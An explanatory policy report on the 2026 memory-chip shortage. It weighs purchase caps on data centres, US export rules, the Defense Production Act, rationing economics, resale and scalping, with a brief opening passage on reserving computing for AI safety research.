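Limiting how companies use their computing could protect safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses, suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their computing to customers and 25% to published safety research, leaving at most 5% for building stronger models. Another option is to pause work on stronger models and give all the computing it uses to safety research. Under Gan's assumptions, this would raise safety research's share of computing from 5% to 55% but make that research only about 2.2 times as productive, because half of its normal progress doesn't depend on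 dedicated computing. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

Inspectors would have to confirm that computing reserved for safety research wasn't being used to make models more capable. This could be hard, because safety researchers also train models and run experiments on them. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safety tests under international supervision. The hardwired pause proposal includes "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could still use chips capable of training.

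### Would cheaper consumer hardware make AI harder to control?

People who want cheaper PCs and people who want to slow AI can both support a limit on large buyers, but they want different things to happen to the chips. A few hundred large data centres are much easier to inspect than millions of homes.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis list limits on sales of personal computers and gaming GPUs among the measures a halt might require, perhaps with compulsory monitoring of some hardware. They rate this measure's technical readiness as low, which on their scale means it has no working prototypes. They hope governments could exempt consumer computers, but say this may not be possible if dangerous models have already spread or need very little computing power.

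For ordinary memory, there is currently little conflict between slowing dangerous AI and supplying consumers. Moving wafers from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to laptop memory would serve both aims, because laptop memory can't train a frontier model by itself.

Graphics cards are more of a problem, because they can do the same kinds of calculation as accelerators. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues could cover GPUs whose combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB, if they are in the same place or networked to work together. A gaming café with 41 cards of 32 GB each would be over the limit. The same cards in 41 separate homes would not be, but they could be if their owners linked them to train a model. New methods of training over slow connections could make such networks more practical, and these networks would be much harder to find than a data centre.

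If algorithms kept improving at the current rate, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor all those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They favour restricting AI research partly because slower algorithmic progress would let people keep buying powerful computers without inspections.

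## How would a limit on large buyers' purchases be written?

A limit on memory purchases would have to state which chips it covers, identify the companies that end up using them, and apply to factories that are mostly in Asia. American export rules already do some of this for AI chips, but none reserves memory for households. The main US emergency law, the Defense Production Act, could give some buyers' orders priority, but Congress wrote it for national defence, and it is poorly suited to securing memory for cheap laptops.

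### Which product?

A cap on HBM alone would probably just lead memory makers to use the freed wafers for server modules. Capping server modules too would still leave out the phone-type memory in Nvidia's AI servers.

A cap on all DRAM closes both gaps but needs a fair unit of measurement. Suppose a cloud company may buy 900 GB. If it buys HBM, it uses wafer area that could have produced about 2,700 GB of DDR5. A cap in gigabytes would therefore favour HBM, the product that leaves the least wafer area for other buyers. The rule could count each gigabyte of HBM as three, but officials would have to revise that number as the ratio rose with each generation.

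A rule that sets a share of wafers avoids the conversion. It might require each maker to use at least 40 of every 100 wafers for phone and PC memory. But officials would depend on the makers for the figures, and data centres could still buy the phone memory once it was made.

Accelerators are easier to count. Few companies sell them, and the US Commerce Department already scores them by total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. A cap on accelerators would reduce demand for HBM, but cloud companies could keep buying DDR5 for general-purpose servers, so the cap would do more to slow AI than to help people buy laptops.

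### Who is the buyer?

A limit based on size alone would cover Apple as well as Amazon. A limit that named AI companies could miss some of the biggest users, because they never buy memory themselves. SK Hynix sells HBM to Nvidia, which mounts it beside accelerators. Server makers buy the accelerators, a cloud company buys the servers, and an AI company such as OpenAI rents them. A cap on OpenAI's own memory purchases might therefore have no effect. A limit would also be hard to apply to Dell, because it builds both laptops and AI servers, and a supplier can't always tell which of them a DDR5 chip will go into.

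The rule would have to cover the memory all the way to its final user. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has tried to do this for accelerators in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't buy the best American chips without a licence, but they could rent them from data centres in other countries. Since November 19, a supplier has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

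A drafter could borrow several of the rule's definitions:

- It adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share computing work, so a customer can't stay under the threshold by renting 400 H100s at each of two connected sites.
- It looks at where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which makes subsidiaries less useful as a disguise.
- It covers indirect access. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes customers that train or provide models for restricted companies.
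- If a data centre won't say who its customers are, its supplier has to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A domestic cap could use a similar threshold to protect small customers. If the cap counted only customers renting more than the equivalent of 750 H100s, a hospital renting ten would not use any of its cloud provider's allowance.

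The rule's test of who is restricted would be harder to copy. Corporate records usually show where a parent company is based, but they can't show whether a server is running a shop's database or an AI model, and the same server may do both in one day. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a user sees, but a company has to file for that exemption. A domestic rule with many such exemptions would need a large staff to check them.

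The November rule may also exceed the agency's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The agency had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. Drafters of a domestic cap on computing would be wise to get clear authority from Congress first.

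### Where and when to count

Officials could count memory when it leaves the maker, when a distributor resells it, or when an owner installs it. Counting at the maker is easiest, because three companies account for most of the world's output. But a maker that ships loose chips to an assembler may not know who will use them. Owners do know, but officials would have to inspect buildings to check their claims. Distributors handle only part of the trade, but if a rule ignored them, a company that had reached its limit could buy more through brokers.

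Officials could check makers' reports against owners' records. The November rule already lets exporters send chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they file monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the date. Similar reports from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would show officials roughly who gets the world's DRAM. Officials would need this information to set a cap without guessing, and collecting it would cost much less than a cap.

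Who gains from a cap depends on its baseline. A cap set at each company's 2026 purchases would maintain the shortage, since data centres already take about half of all DRAM by capacity. A 2024 baseline would return more memory to phones and PCs, but a cloud company founded in 2025 couldn't buy any. A third option is to cap each buyer at a percentage of current output, so the cap would rise as new factories open. The British petition's limit of 10% of available parts works this way, but the petition doesn't specify whether "available" includes servers that a cloud company imports for its own use.

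Petitioners have asked for a cap for each fiscal quarter, which is a short period for this market. In November the wait for DRAM was 19 weeks, and a quarter lasts 13, so the rule would have to specify whether a purchase counts when it is ordered or when it is delivered. Companies also buy in bursts as data-centre halls become ready, so one that bought nothing for three quarters might need a year's memory in the fourth. An annual cap would work better, especially if companies could carry over a little of their unused allowance.

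### What about signed contracts?

A cap that exempted existing contracts would leave most of SK Hynix's memory committed to its current buyers for three years, because the company has sold out through 2029. Buyers would also rush to sign more contracts before the rule took effect. The drafter can prevent the rush by exempting only contracts signed before the day the government announced the cap.

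Overriding the contracts would free memory sooner, but the law would have to settle who pays. Many cloud companies have take-or-pay agreements, which require them to pay for chips even if they don't take them. If the law blocked delivery but left the payment due, the chipmaker could collect from the cloud company and then sell the same chips to Dell. The law should therefore cancel the payment too, or make the chipmaker refund what it earns from the second sale. Either way, the chipmaker may demand compensation, particularly if it had borrowed to build a factory relying on the contract.

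A phased cap is a compromise that could allow 90% of contracted deliveries in the first year, 75% in the second and 60% in the third. The November rule's transition was much shorter. Data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to get a licence, and shipments already on their way could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. That may be reasonable for a security rule, but a memory buyer who has prepaid 30% of a five-year contract would have a better claim to more time.

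### Four ways to share 100 units

Suppose makers can supply 100 units of memory and five buyers want 130. The larger cloud company will pay the most, followed by the smaller cloud company, a phone maker, a PC maker, and a group of carmakers and other small firms. Without a rule, makers fill the highest bids first. The table compares that result with four designs:

- a per-buyer cap, which lets nobody buy more than 30 units;
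- a set-aside, which reserves 35 units for everyone except the cloud companies;
- a priority order, which requires makers to fill the small firms' orders first;
- a ratio rule, which lets makers sell the cloud companies 1.5 units for each unit they sell to anyone else.

| Buyer (units wanted) | No rule | Per-buyer cap | Set-aside | Priority order | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger cloud company (50) | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
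| Smaller cloud company (30) | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Phone maker (25) | 20 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| PC maker (15) | 0 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Carmakers and small firms (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The small firms get memory only under the priority order. The other designs take memory from at least one cloud company, but the phone and PC makers outbid the small firms for it. But the priority order takes the memory from the phone maker, which was the lowest bidder still being served, and takes none from the cloud companies. Anyone who wants the memory to come from data centres has to combine priority for small firms with a limit on the cloud companies.

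The set-aside and the ratio rule both leave the larger cloud company's purchases unchanged and cut the smaller one's by half or more, so a limit on large buyers could strengthen the largest of them. The drafter could prevent this by setting each cloud company's limit in proportion to its past purchases.

Officials could also divide the 35 reserved units in proportion to what each buyer ordered. The phone maker would get 17.5, the PC maker 10.5 and the small firms 7. But the PC maker could double its order to 30 and receive about 16, more than it needs. Past purchases are a better guide than current orders because buyers can't inflate them later.

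The designs also have different effects when supply recovers. If output rose to 150 units, makers could meet all demand with 20 units to spare, and a set-aside of 35 would do no harm. The per-buyer cap would still limit the larger cloud company to 30. The ratio rule would limit the cloud companies to 75 units, because the other buyers want only 50, so the cloud companies would have too few chips while others went unsold. A cap or ratio therefore needs to expire automatically, perhaps when delivery times fall back to the eight weeks typical of a balanced market.

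### The H200 rule and the GAIN AI Act

The United States already has a ratio rule with a priority condition, which governs exports to China of Nvidia's H200 accelerator and similar or weaker chips. Before January 2026, officials denied licences for these exports by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth, if the exporter meets several conditions.

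Under the volume limit, the total TPP of a product that the exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of that product it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers by then, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. As those customers moved to newer chips, the allowance would stop growing.

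The exporter must also certify that there is enough supply in the United States. It may not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new American order for any of its "advanced-node integrated circuits", allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the exports won't divert capacity at foundries (the factories that make processors) from similar or better chips for American users.

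The certification is hard to verify. An independent laboratory has to test the chips' performance before export, but no independent party has to confirm that American customers aren't waiting. The agency says it will routinely check the relevant claims using whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Exporters also have some discretion in interpreting "normal lead times", because a 19-week wait can start to look normal in a long shortage.

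The certification mentions foundries but not memory factories, although every H200 needs HBM. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), warned that the DRAM shortage might make the requirement impossible to meet. He cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Each H200 contains 141 GB of HBM, so making the other 1.3 million would take about 183 million GB. The wafer area needed for that much HBM could instead produce enough DDR5 for roughly 17 million 32 GB kits.

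But the rule wouldn't send those wafers to PC makers. It gives American buyers of advanced chips priority over Chinese ones, and most American buyers of H200s are cloud and AI companies. Those companies could take all the HBM that the rule kept from China.

The GAIN AI Act would put a similar preference into law, requiring exporters to give American customers the first chance to buy advanced AI chips. The Senate included a version in its annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act that December. Moolenaar said the January certification does what that bill proposes. A statute would be harder for a later administration to withdraw than a licensing policy, but households would still gain nothing directly from it.

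### What carmakers and retailers asked for

Senator Bernie Moreno's appeal comes closer to helping ordinary buyers. His April letter, published by his office, warned that some Ohio car plants could stop as early as May for lack of memory chips. The car industry supports about 329,400 jobs in the state. But the letter contains no quota, penalty or definition of a fully supplied industry.

A drafter writing the restriction on foreign sales from his press release into law would first have to choose that definition. One option is to let a maker export only after it has filled every American carmaker's order, but that would give carmakers a reason to order more than they need. Another is to guarantee carmakers the amount they bought in a normal year, plus a small margin. Cars are an easier case than laptops because Micron is expanding its factory in Manassas, Virginia, to make the older memory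 that cars mostly use. Restricting exports from that factory might help Ohio, but it would do little for people who want DDR5 kits.

In a letter sent on June 3, NCTA (2026) and eight other trade associations asked the administration to "work with memory chipmakers and chip buyers". Besides measures to expand supply, they suggested using recent trade and investment deals, looking at whether chip subsidies could serve the same goals, and tracking supply and demand closely. CSIS summarised one of their requests as a call to distribute existing capacity to consumer-facing firms. The letter can be read that way, but it does not specify a share for any industry. Its signatories compete with each other for the same chips, so a carmakers' association and a retailers' association would probably support a quota in principle but disagree over the numbers.

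Democrats hadn't proposed an allocation either. In July, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department to ask how it planned to deal with rising prices (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He blamed delays in chip subsidies and cited an estimate that 22% fewer phones under $400 would be on the market for the rest of 2026 and in 2027.

### What could the president order?

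The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest existing tool. It lets the president impose priority orders, which companies must accept, and allocate scarce materials. Some of the designs in the table have names in Commerce Department regulations under the Act. A "set-aside" makes a company reserve capacity for priority orders, and an "allotment" sets the maximum amount of a material that may go to a specific use.

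Priority orders are routine in defence contracting, and a supplier that receives one must pass the priority on to its own suppliers. A priority rating might have helped W5 Technologies, the Arizona defence firm whose servers went to a larger customer. If its contract had carried one, W5 could have passed it to the server maker, which would then have had to fill W5's order before any unrated one.

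Using the Act to help households is much harder to justify, because its powers are for "national defense", which includes the military, energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure. A lawyer could argue that this covers telephone networks, and perhaps medical equipment, but would struggle to include game consoles. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship for civilian buyers.

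Presidents have stretched the definition before. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. If that is right, a determined president might find a way to cover memory for cars or even PCs. But the same flexibility would let a president favour data centres. The H200 rule describes American leadership in AI as a benefit to national security, and an administration that shares this view could put Amazon's server orders ahead of everyone else's.

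The Act also restricts hoarding. Once the president has designated a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need, or stockpile it to resell above market prices. This is the closest the Act comes to limiting buyers. It would work better against brokers than against cloud companies, which install most of what they buy and could argue that they need it all. The maximum fine for breaking an order is $10,000, which is trivial in this market, but a court can also impose up to a year in prison.

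The president can't use the Act to control prices without specific approval from Congress. Congress let the original powers to set price ceilings and requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. An official could put a PC maker first in the queue, but the PC maker would still have to pay what Samsung charged.

It is unclear whether the Act is still in force and, if so, for how long. Most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. President Trump's administration evidently considered it still in force on October 22, when he used it to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Congress may have extended it in the temporary funding law, which runs to December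 11 according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). If so, the powers could lapse on that date.

A lapse would matter most for new contracts. The Act also lapsed in October and November 2025, and the law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during a lapse, but could arguably keep placing priority orders under contracts that were already rated. A memory allocation that began shortly before a lapse might therefore continue for its first customers but exclude anyone who applied later.

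A bill in Congress would extend the Act for five years. But an amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit any control of civilian distribution to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress that defence required it. Under the amendment, an allocation that began in January 2027 would have to end by about the middle of 2028, and the main new memory factories are not due to start production until that year.

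Export law is no better a basis for protecting household supply. Both the January and November rules rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs officials to restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The law it replaced also let them restrict exports to protect the domestic economy from a drain of scarce materials. A rule whose stated purpose was to make laptops cheaper would be open to challenge, so a serious purchase cap would need a new statute.

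### Factories outside American jurisdiction

A new statute would still reach only some of the companies involved. Micron makes under 2% of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS, and government funding is meant to help raise that to 10% over the next decade. Samsung and SK Hynix make no memory there. Micron had 20.6% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so if revenue is a fair guide to output, American factories supply about 0.4% of the world's DRAM. Banning its export would have little effect outside the car industry.

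Congress has much more power over the buyers than over Korean chipmakers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are American companies, so a US law could limit what they buy from Samsung in Korea, even for a data centre in Finland. But the law couldn't determine who gets the chips they don't buy. South Korea's government is best placed to require Samsung and SK Hynix to reserve some chips for consumers.

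The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, a Korean or Taiwanese company can need an American licence to ship certain advanced chips. American officials can use this rule to block a sale, but they can't use it to directly order Samsung to make laptop memory for Dell. They could try to influence supply indirectly by granting HBM export licences only to makers that also kept American device makers supplied. That would extend the H200 rule's approach to allied companies, and South Korea would probably object.

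Even large subsidies give Washington limited influence over memory makers. SK Hynix was promised $458 million for a factory in Indiana, but in the third quarter of 2026 it earned more than that from DRAM every day. The government awarded Micron about $6 billion, which equals about two weeks of its DRAM revenue. If a grant required either company to give up its best-paying customers, the company would lose far more than the grant was worth.

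Other governments have powers that could extend to memory, though this doesn't mean they plan to use them. South Korea can issue emergency supply orders under its price-stabilisation law, as it did for face masks in 2020. Japan subsidises Micron's Hiroshima factory under a scheme that expects recipients to help when supply is tight, for example by raising output. The European Union's 2023 Chips Act allows priority orders in a declared crisis, but they bind only factories that accepted the duty in return for official status or public support. None of the three big DRAM makers has a memory factory in the EU. China has jurisdiction over CXMT, the fourth-largest DRAM maker, and over the Korean companies' factories on its territory.

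If the United States reserved American-made memory for its own industries, these governments could do the same. South Korea has its own phone and car makers that need DRAM, and it controls far more of the supply. If each country kept its output at home, Ohio's carmakers would get first access to 0.4% of the world's DRAM but lower priority for the rest.

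## What would a purchase limit do to prices, supply and resale?

A limit on data centres' purchases would make memory cheaper for everyone else, at least at first. But data centres would then be willing to pay several times the consumer price for the same chips, so anyone who could buy chips as a consumer and resell them to data centres would make money.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Memory makers can supply 100 units, whatever the price. At a price of P, data-centre operators want 90 − 2P units and consumers, including the companies that build phones and PCs, want 60 − 3P. Together they want 150 − 5P, which equals 100 when the price is 10. Data-centre operators then buy 70 units and consumers buy 30.

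Suppose a law caps data centres at 55 units. Makers have 45 left for consumers, who will buy that many only if the price falls to 5. Data centres would want 55 units even at a price of 17.5, so one more unit is worth 17.5 to them. Anyone who buys a unit at the consumer price and resells it to a data centre for 17.5 makes a profit of 12.5.

Consumers gain 187.5 in total. They save 5 on each of the 30 units they were already buying, which makes 150. They also buy 15 more units and gain an average of 2.5 on each, which adds 37.5.

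The cap doesn't settle what data centres pay for their 55 units, and that price decides who bears the cost:

| Price data centres pay | Consumers | Makers | Data centres | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 | +187.5 | +187.5 | −468.75 | −93.75 |
| 10 | +187.5 | −225 | −56.25 | −93.75 |
| 5 | +187.5 | −500 | +218.75 | −93.75 |

The combined loss is always 93.75, because the cap moves 15 units from buyers who value them at between 10 and 17.5 each to buyers who value them at between 5 and 10 each.

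In a shortage, makers could probably charge close to 17.5. But a cloud company whose long-term agreement sets a price ceiling near the old price would lose much less. If data centres paid only 5, AI companies would gain from a limit meant to restrain them, because it would work like an agreement not to bid against each other.

### What the example leaves out

Real consumers probably respond less to price than the ones in the example. Phone and PC shipments have fallen by only about a fifth, while the price of ordinary DRAM has more than tripled. The comparison is rough, because device prices rose much less than memory prices and some makers put less memory in each device. If consumers do respond weakly, a modest amount of extra memory would greatly lower the price they pay, but resale would also be more profitable.

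The example also treats all memory as interchangeable. HBM uses about three times as much silicon per unit as laptop memory, so if data centres bought 5 fewer units of HBM, makers could produce about 15 more units of laptop memory. Data centres would have to give up 15 units of server DDR5 to free the same amount.

Fairness also matters, because the totals count a gain to a household the same as an equal gain to Amazon. If data centres pay 17.5, the cap breaks even once a household's gains count 1.5 times as much as a company's. Many people would accept that weighting for a cheap phone, but fewer would for a gaming PC.

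### When does rationing serve need better than price?

Defenders of markets often argue that a high price directs a scarce good to the people who want it most, and critics usually reply that it directs the good to the people with the most money. Both arguments are partly right in the small model Weitzman built in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity* (1977).

In the model, a person buys A − BλP + ε units. A and B are constants, and ε measures how far the person's need is above or below average. The term λ is the value of an extra dollar to that person, which is higher for poor people, so they cut back more when the price rises. The ideal share is what each person would buy if all incomes were the same, or the average amount plus ε. Weitzman scores each system by its average squared distance from that ideal:

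- An equal ration ignores need, so its error is the variance of ε.
- A market price takes account of need but also of income, so its error is B²P² times the variance of λ.

Allocating by price works better than rationing when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal, and worse when needs are similar or incomes are very unequal.

Take four invented households that share 96 GB of memory:

| Household | Ideal share | Share at the market price | Equal ration |
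|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 32 GB | 42 GB | 24 GB |
| Rich, low need | 16 GB | 26 GB | 24 GB |
| Poor, high need | 32 GB | 22 GB | 24 GB |
| Poor, low need | 16 GB | 6 GB | 24 GB |

Under the market, a rich household that needs little memory gets more than a poor household that needs a lot. Each household's share is 10 GB away from its ideal amount under the market and 8 GB away under rationing, so rationing does better, with a squared error of 64 per household compared with 100. If extra supply halved the price, the market's errors would shrink to 5 GB per household and it would do better than rationing.

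Weitzman notes that, other things being equal, a higher price strengthens the case for rationing. By that logic, the case for rationing memory is stronger now than it was before the price of a 32 GB kit more than quadrupled.

But people's needs for memory vary a lot. A phone works well with 8 GB, while a video editor's computer may need 128 GB, so an equal ration would suit neither. Weitzman also limited his argument to goods whose fair distribution society values for its own sake, such as basic food, shelter and medical help. A cheap phone might qualify where people can't apply for a job or use a bank without one, but the case for a faster games machine is weaker.

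A purchase cap divides memory between data centres and consumers, then leaves the market to share out the consumers' part, unlike the rationing Weitzman modelled. Rich households can still outbid poor ones, but they would do so less. The market's error depends on the square of the price, so the fall from 10 to 5 in the first example would cut that error to a quarter.

Weitzman also left out what happens to the money buyers pay, and warned that this might be the most relevant consideration. In 2026 that money goes to three chipmakers with record profits. Taxing those profits and giving the proceeds to poor households might help those households more than a cap would, because they could spend the money on something other than memory.

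### Would makers build fewer factories?

Weitzman's model and the worked example both hold supply fixed, but the trade association SEMI based its case against intervention on what could happen when supply can change. In its letter of July 1, 2026, SEMI warned that government interference in pricing or capacity could end up "prolonging the demand downturn". The wording is odd, because the rest of the letter is about a surge in demand. Constantin (2026), in *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*, took the phrase to mean that intervention would make the supply squeeze worse.

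SEMI didn't explain how that would happen, but the worked example suggests one way. Suppose a new factory could make memory for 7 a unit. It is worth building when the price is 10. But if the law fixes data centres' purchases at 55 units, every extra unit would go to consumers, who pay 5 or less, and the factory would lose money. Makers could therefore have less reason to expand under a cap even if they earned more in total, as they do in the top row of the first table.

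A cap that grows with output avoids most of this problem. If each maker could sell 55% of its output to data centres at 17.5 and the rest to consumers at 5, an extra unit would bring in about 11.9 on average, more than without a cap. SEMI's warning is therefore strongest against a fixed limit with no end date. It is weaker against a limit that ends before 2028, when the main new factories are due to start production, provided makers believe it will end.

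SEMI's letter also projected that memory output would grow by 19% a year. SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026) described this as growth in production capacity, but SEMI was measuring bits, and makers can increase output without adding capacity by fitting more bits on each wafer. Capacity may grow more slowly, since SiliconANGLE reported that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to double theirs over five years, or about 15% a year.

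Data centres could take most of the 19% growth in DRAM output. Server memory and HBM already make up about half of all DRAM produced. If their supply grew by 27% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, and total output grew by 19%, other buyers would get about 11% more.

### How far does SEMI's interest explain its argument?

SEMI represents the three big memory makers, which profit from the shortage, but in the worked example they would also gain from a cap if they could charge data centres 17.5. A chipmaker concerned only with profit might therefore welcome a cap, as long as the government left prices alone. SEMI's objection to interference with "pricing" looks more self-interested than its objection to interference with capacity, because a rule forcing makers to sell to everyone at 5 would cost them 500 in the example.

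SEMI also has more than 3,000 member companies, many of which sell machines and chemicals to chip factories. These suppliers earn more when chipmakers build factories, so they have an interest in greater supply, as consumers do. The same letter asks for a longer-lasting tax credit for chip factories, so SEMI doesn't oppose all government influence on capacity.

A lawsuit bears on whether memory makers respond to high prices by building as much as they can. According to Tom's Hardware's *Electronics manufacturers set up memory 'war rooms'*, the plaintiffs allege that the three makers coordinated their shift to HBM to cut production of older memory. The judge has called collusion plausible, which is far short of finding that it happened. If the makers did collude, high prices would be leading to less new supply than SEMI implies, and a cap would discourage less construction. The suit is not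 evidence that a cap would increase supply, however, and a successful case might increase it more directly by making the three firms compete.

### How much would leak back through resale?

Suppose buyers on the consumer side resell 10 of their 45 units to data centres. That leaves 35 units for other consumers and raises their price from 5 to 8.33, which reverses two-thirds of the price cut they got from the cap. Data centres now have 65 units and would pay 12.5 for another, so the profit on further resale falls from 12.5 a unit to 4.17. If resale reached 15 units, the price would return to 10 for everyone, cancelling the cap's effect.

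Resale has costs, such as testing chips, disguising their destination and risking a penalty. If these costs came to 5 a unit, resellers would stop at 9 units, because the tenth would earn them less than it cost. Consumers would then pay 8, so even fairly expensive resale would undo most of the benefit.

To stop resale completely, the government would have to raise the cost of reselling to 12.5 a unit. If officials caught one resale in ten, the fine would have to be 125 a unit, or 25 times the chip's price in the consumer market. A fixed fine per offence would do little to deter someone reselling thousands of chips at once.

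Economists often see resale as a benefit because it moves goods to buyers who will pay more for them. In the example, reselling 10 units recovers all but about 10 of the 93.75 lost to the cap. Weitzman agreed that people are better off if they can sell their ration tickets, but pointed out that resale doesn't necessarily get more of the good to those who need it most. Enforcing a ban on resale also costs money. *Which allocation system is more effective*, a 1996 extension of his model, concluded that rationing without resale is less efficient because the government has to pay for distribution.

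A government could accept resale and decide who profits from it. If each household received a tradable right to buy some memory, data centres that wanted extra chips would have to buy those rights from households. Under an ordinary cap, that profit would go to brokers and to companies that happened to have spare stock.

### What happened to graphics cards?

The graphics-card shortage of 2020–2022 shows how quickly resellers respond to a price gap. Gamers were competing for cards with people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Peddie estimated in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* that miners and speculators took about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or around 700,000 cards worth $500 million.

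Nobody could count the miners' purchases directly, so Peddie tracked the number of cards sold per PC and attributed the excess over the normal trend to mining, assuming that miners don't buy ordinary PCs. His method missed gamers who mined on the side, and he thought the estimate was less precise than in the 2017 mining boom because parts were scarce everywhere.

Resellers used bots, programs that search shops for stock and buy it immediately. Cards on eBay cost about twice the retail price. According to Peddie, the extra money went to distributors and, above all, speculators, rather than to Nvidia and its rival AMD. Buyers were willing to pay more than the manufacturers' suggested prices, so anyone who got a card at the official price could resell it at a profit.

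In the memory shortage, shops have raised prices instead. In November 2025 the American chain Micro Center took the prices off its memory display and told customers to ask a sales associate, Tom's Hardware reported. Resellers make less profit when shops charge as much as buyers will pay. A purchase cap would create a new price gap between consumers and data centres.

The tools for fast resale already exist, and bots still watch memory listings closely. In August 2026 they made up 91% of visits to one retailer's DDR5 pages, or about ten for every visit by a real shopper, according to Tom's Hardware's *DDR5 scalper bots now outnumber shoppers 10 to 1*. In an operation documented in March, bots checked each of 91 listings about once every 6.5 seconds. The figures come from DataDome, which sells bot-blocking software, and the 91% covers a single unnamed shop. Visits aren't purchases, so the figures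 don't show how much memory bots buy.

### Retail lotteries

In 2021 the American retailer Newegg tried to counter bots by choosing buyers at random in a lottery called the Newegg Shuffle. About 100,000 people usually entered, and Tom's Hardware's *Your Odds of Winning Newegg Shuffle Are Just 0.01%* put the chance of winning any one draw at 0.01%, or about ten winners per 100,000 entrants.

A lottery removes the advantage of speed, but it gives people a reason to enter many times under different names. Newegg blocks customers who run several accounts and claims to stop "millions of bot attempts every day", but it hasn't shown how many get through.

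Newegg also kept part of the price gap by selling some cards in bundles, so a winner might have to buy a part they didn't want. When card prices fell in 2022, a new card on eBay was often cheaper than one from the lottery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Newegg Says Curiously Dormant Shuffle Will Return*. Sellers have revived bundling for memory. TweakTown's *RAM shortages see distributors 'forcing' RAM buyers to buy a motherboard* reported that distributors in some countries were selling memory only with a motherboard. A law that held down the consumer price of memory without covering bundles could leave buyers paying almost as much as before.

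### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards less useful to miners. The RTX 3060, launched in February 2021, had a driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) that could detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia also sold separate mining cards that couldn't drive a screen. It said these used chips that didn't meet the standard for gaming cards, so they wouldn't reduce the supply for gamers.

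In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Cards it had already sold kept their full mining speed.

Miners defeated the limiter in stages:

- Nvidia published a driver without the limit by mistake and soon withdrew it.
- The mining program NBMiner found a way to restore about 70% of full speed.
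- In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit completely on some cards. One RTX 3080 Ti went from 85–88 million calculations a second to 117 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.
- NiceHash later unlocked 90% of the speed of the last two models. By its account, every card in the RTX 30 series was then at least 90% unlocked (Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock*).

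The limiter still gave gamers about a year of partial protection, though it is hard to say how much it helped. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) noted that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, so the shortage was easing before NiceHash released its workaround. Mining had also become less profitable, which would have reduced miners' demand with or without a limiter.

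A similar limiter might work for a while on graphics cards that people use for AI, because the driver handles the card's calculations. But it would have to distinguish AI training from the many games and programs that now use AI, which is much harder than spotting one mining algorithm. A limiter wouldn't work on memory chips, because they store whatever the processor sends them and can't detect what it is for. Makers could separate the markets only by packaging the chips differently, for example in modules that don't fit a server, but a workshop could move the chips to another module.

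### Limits on each customer

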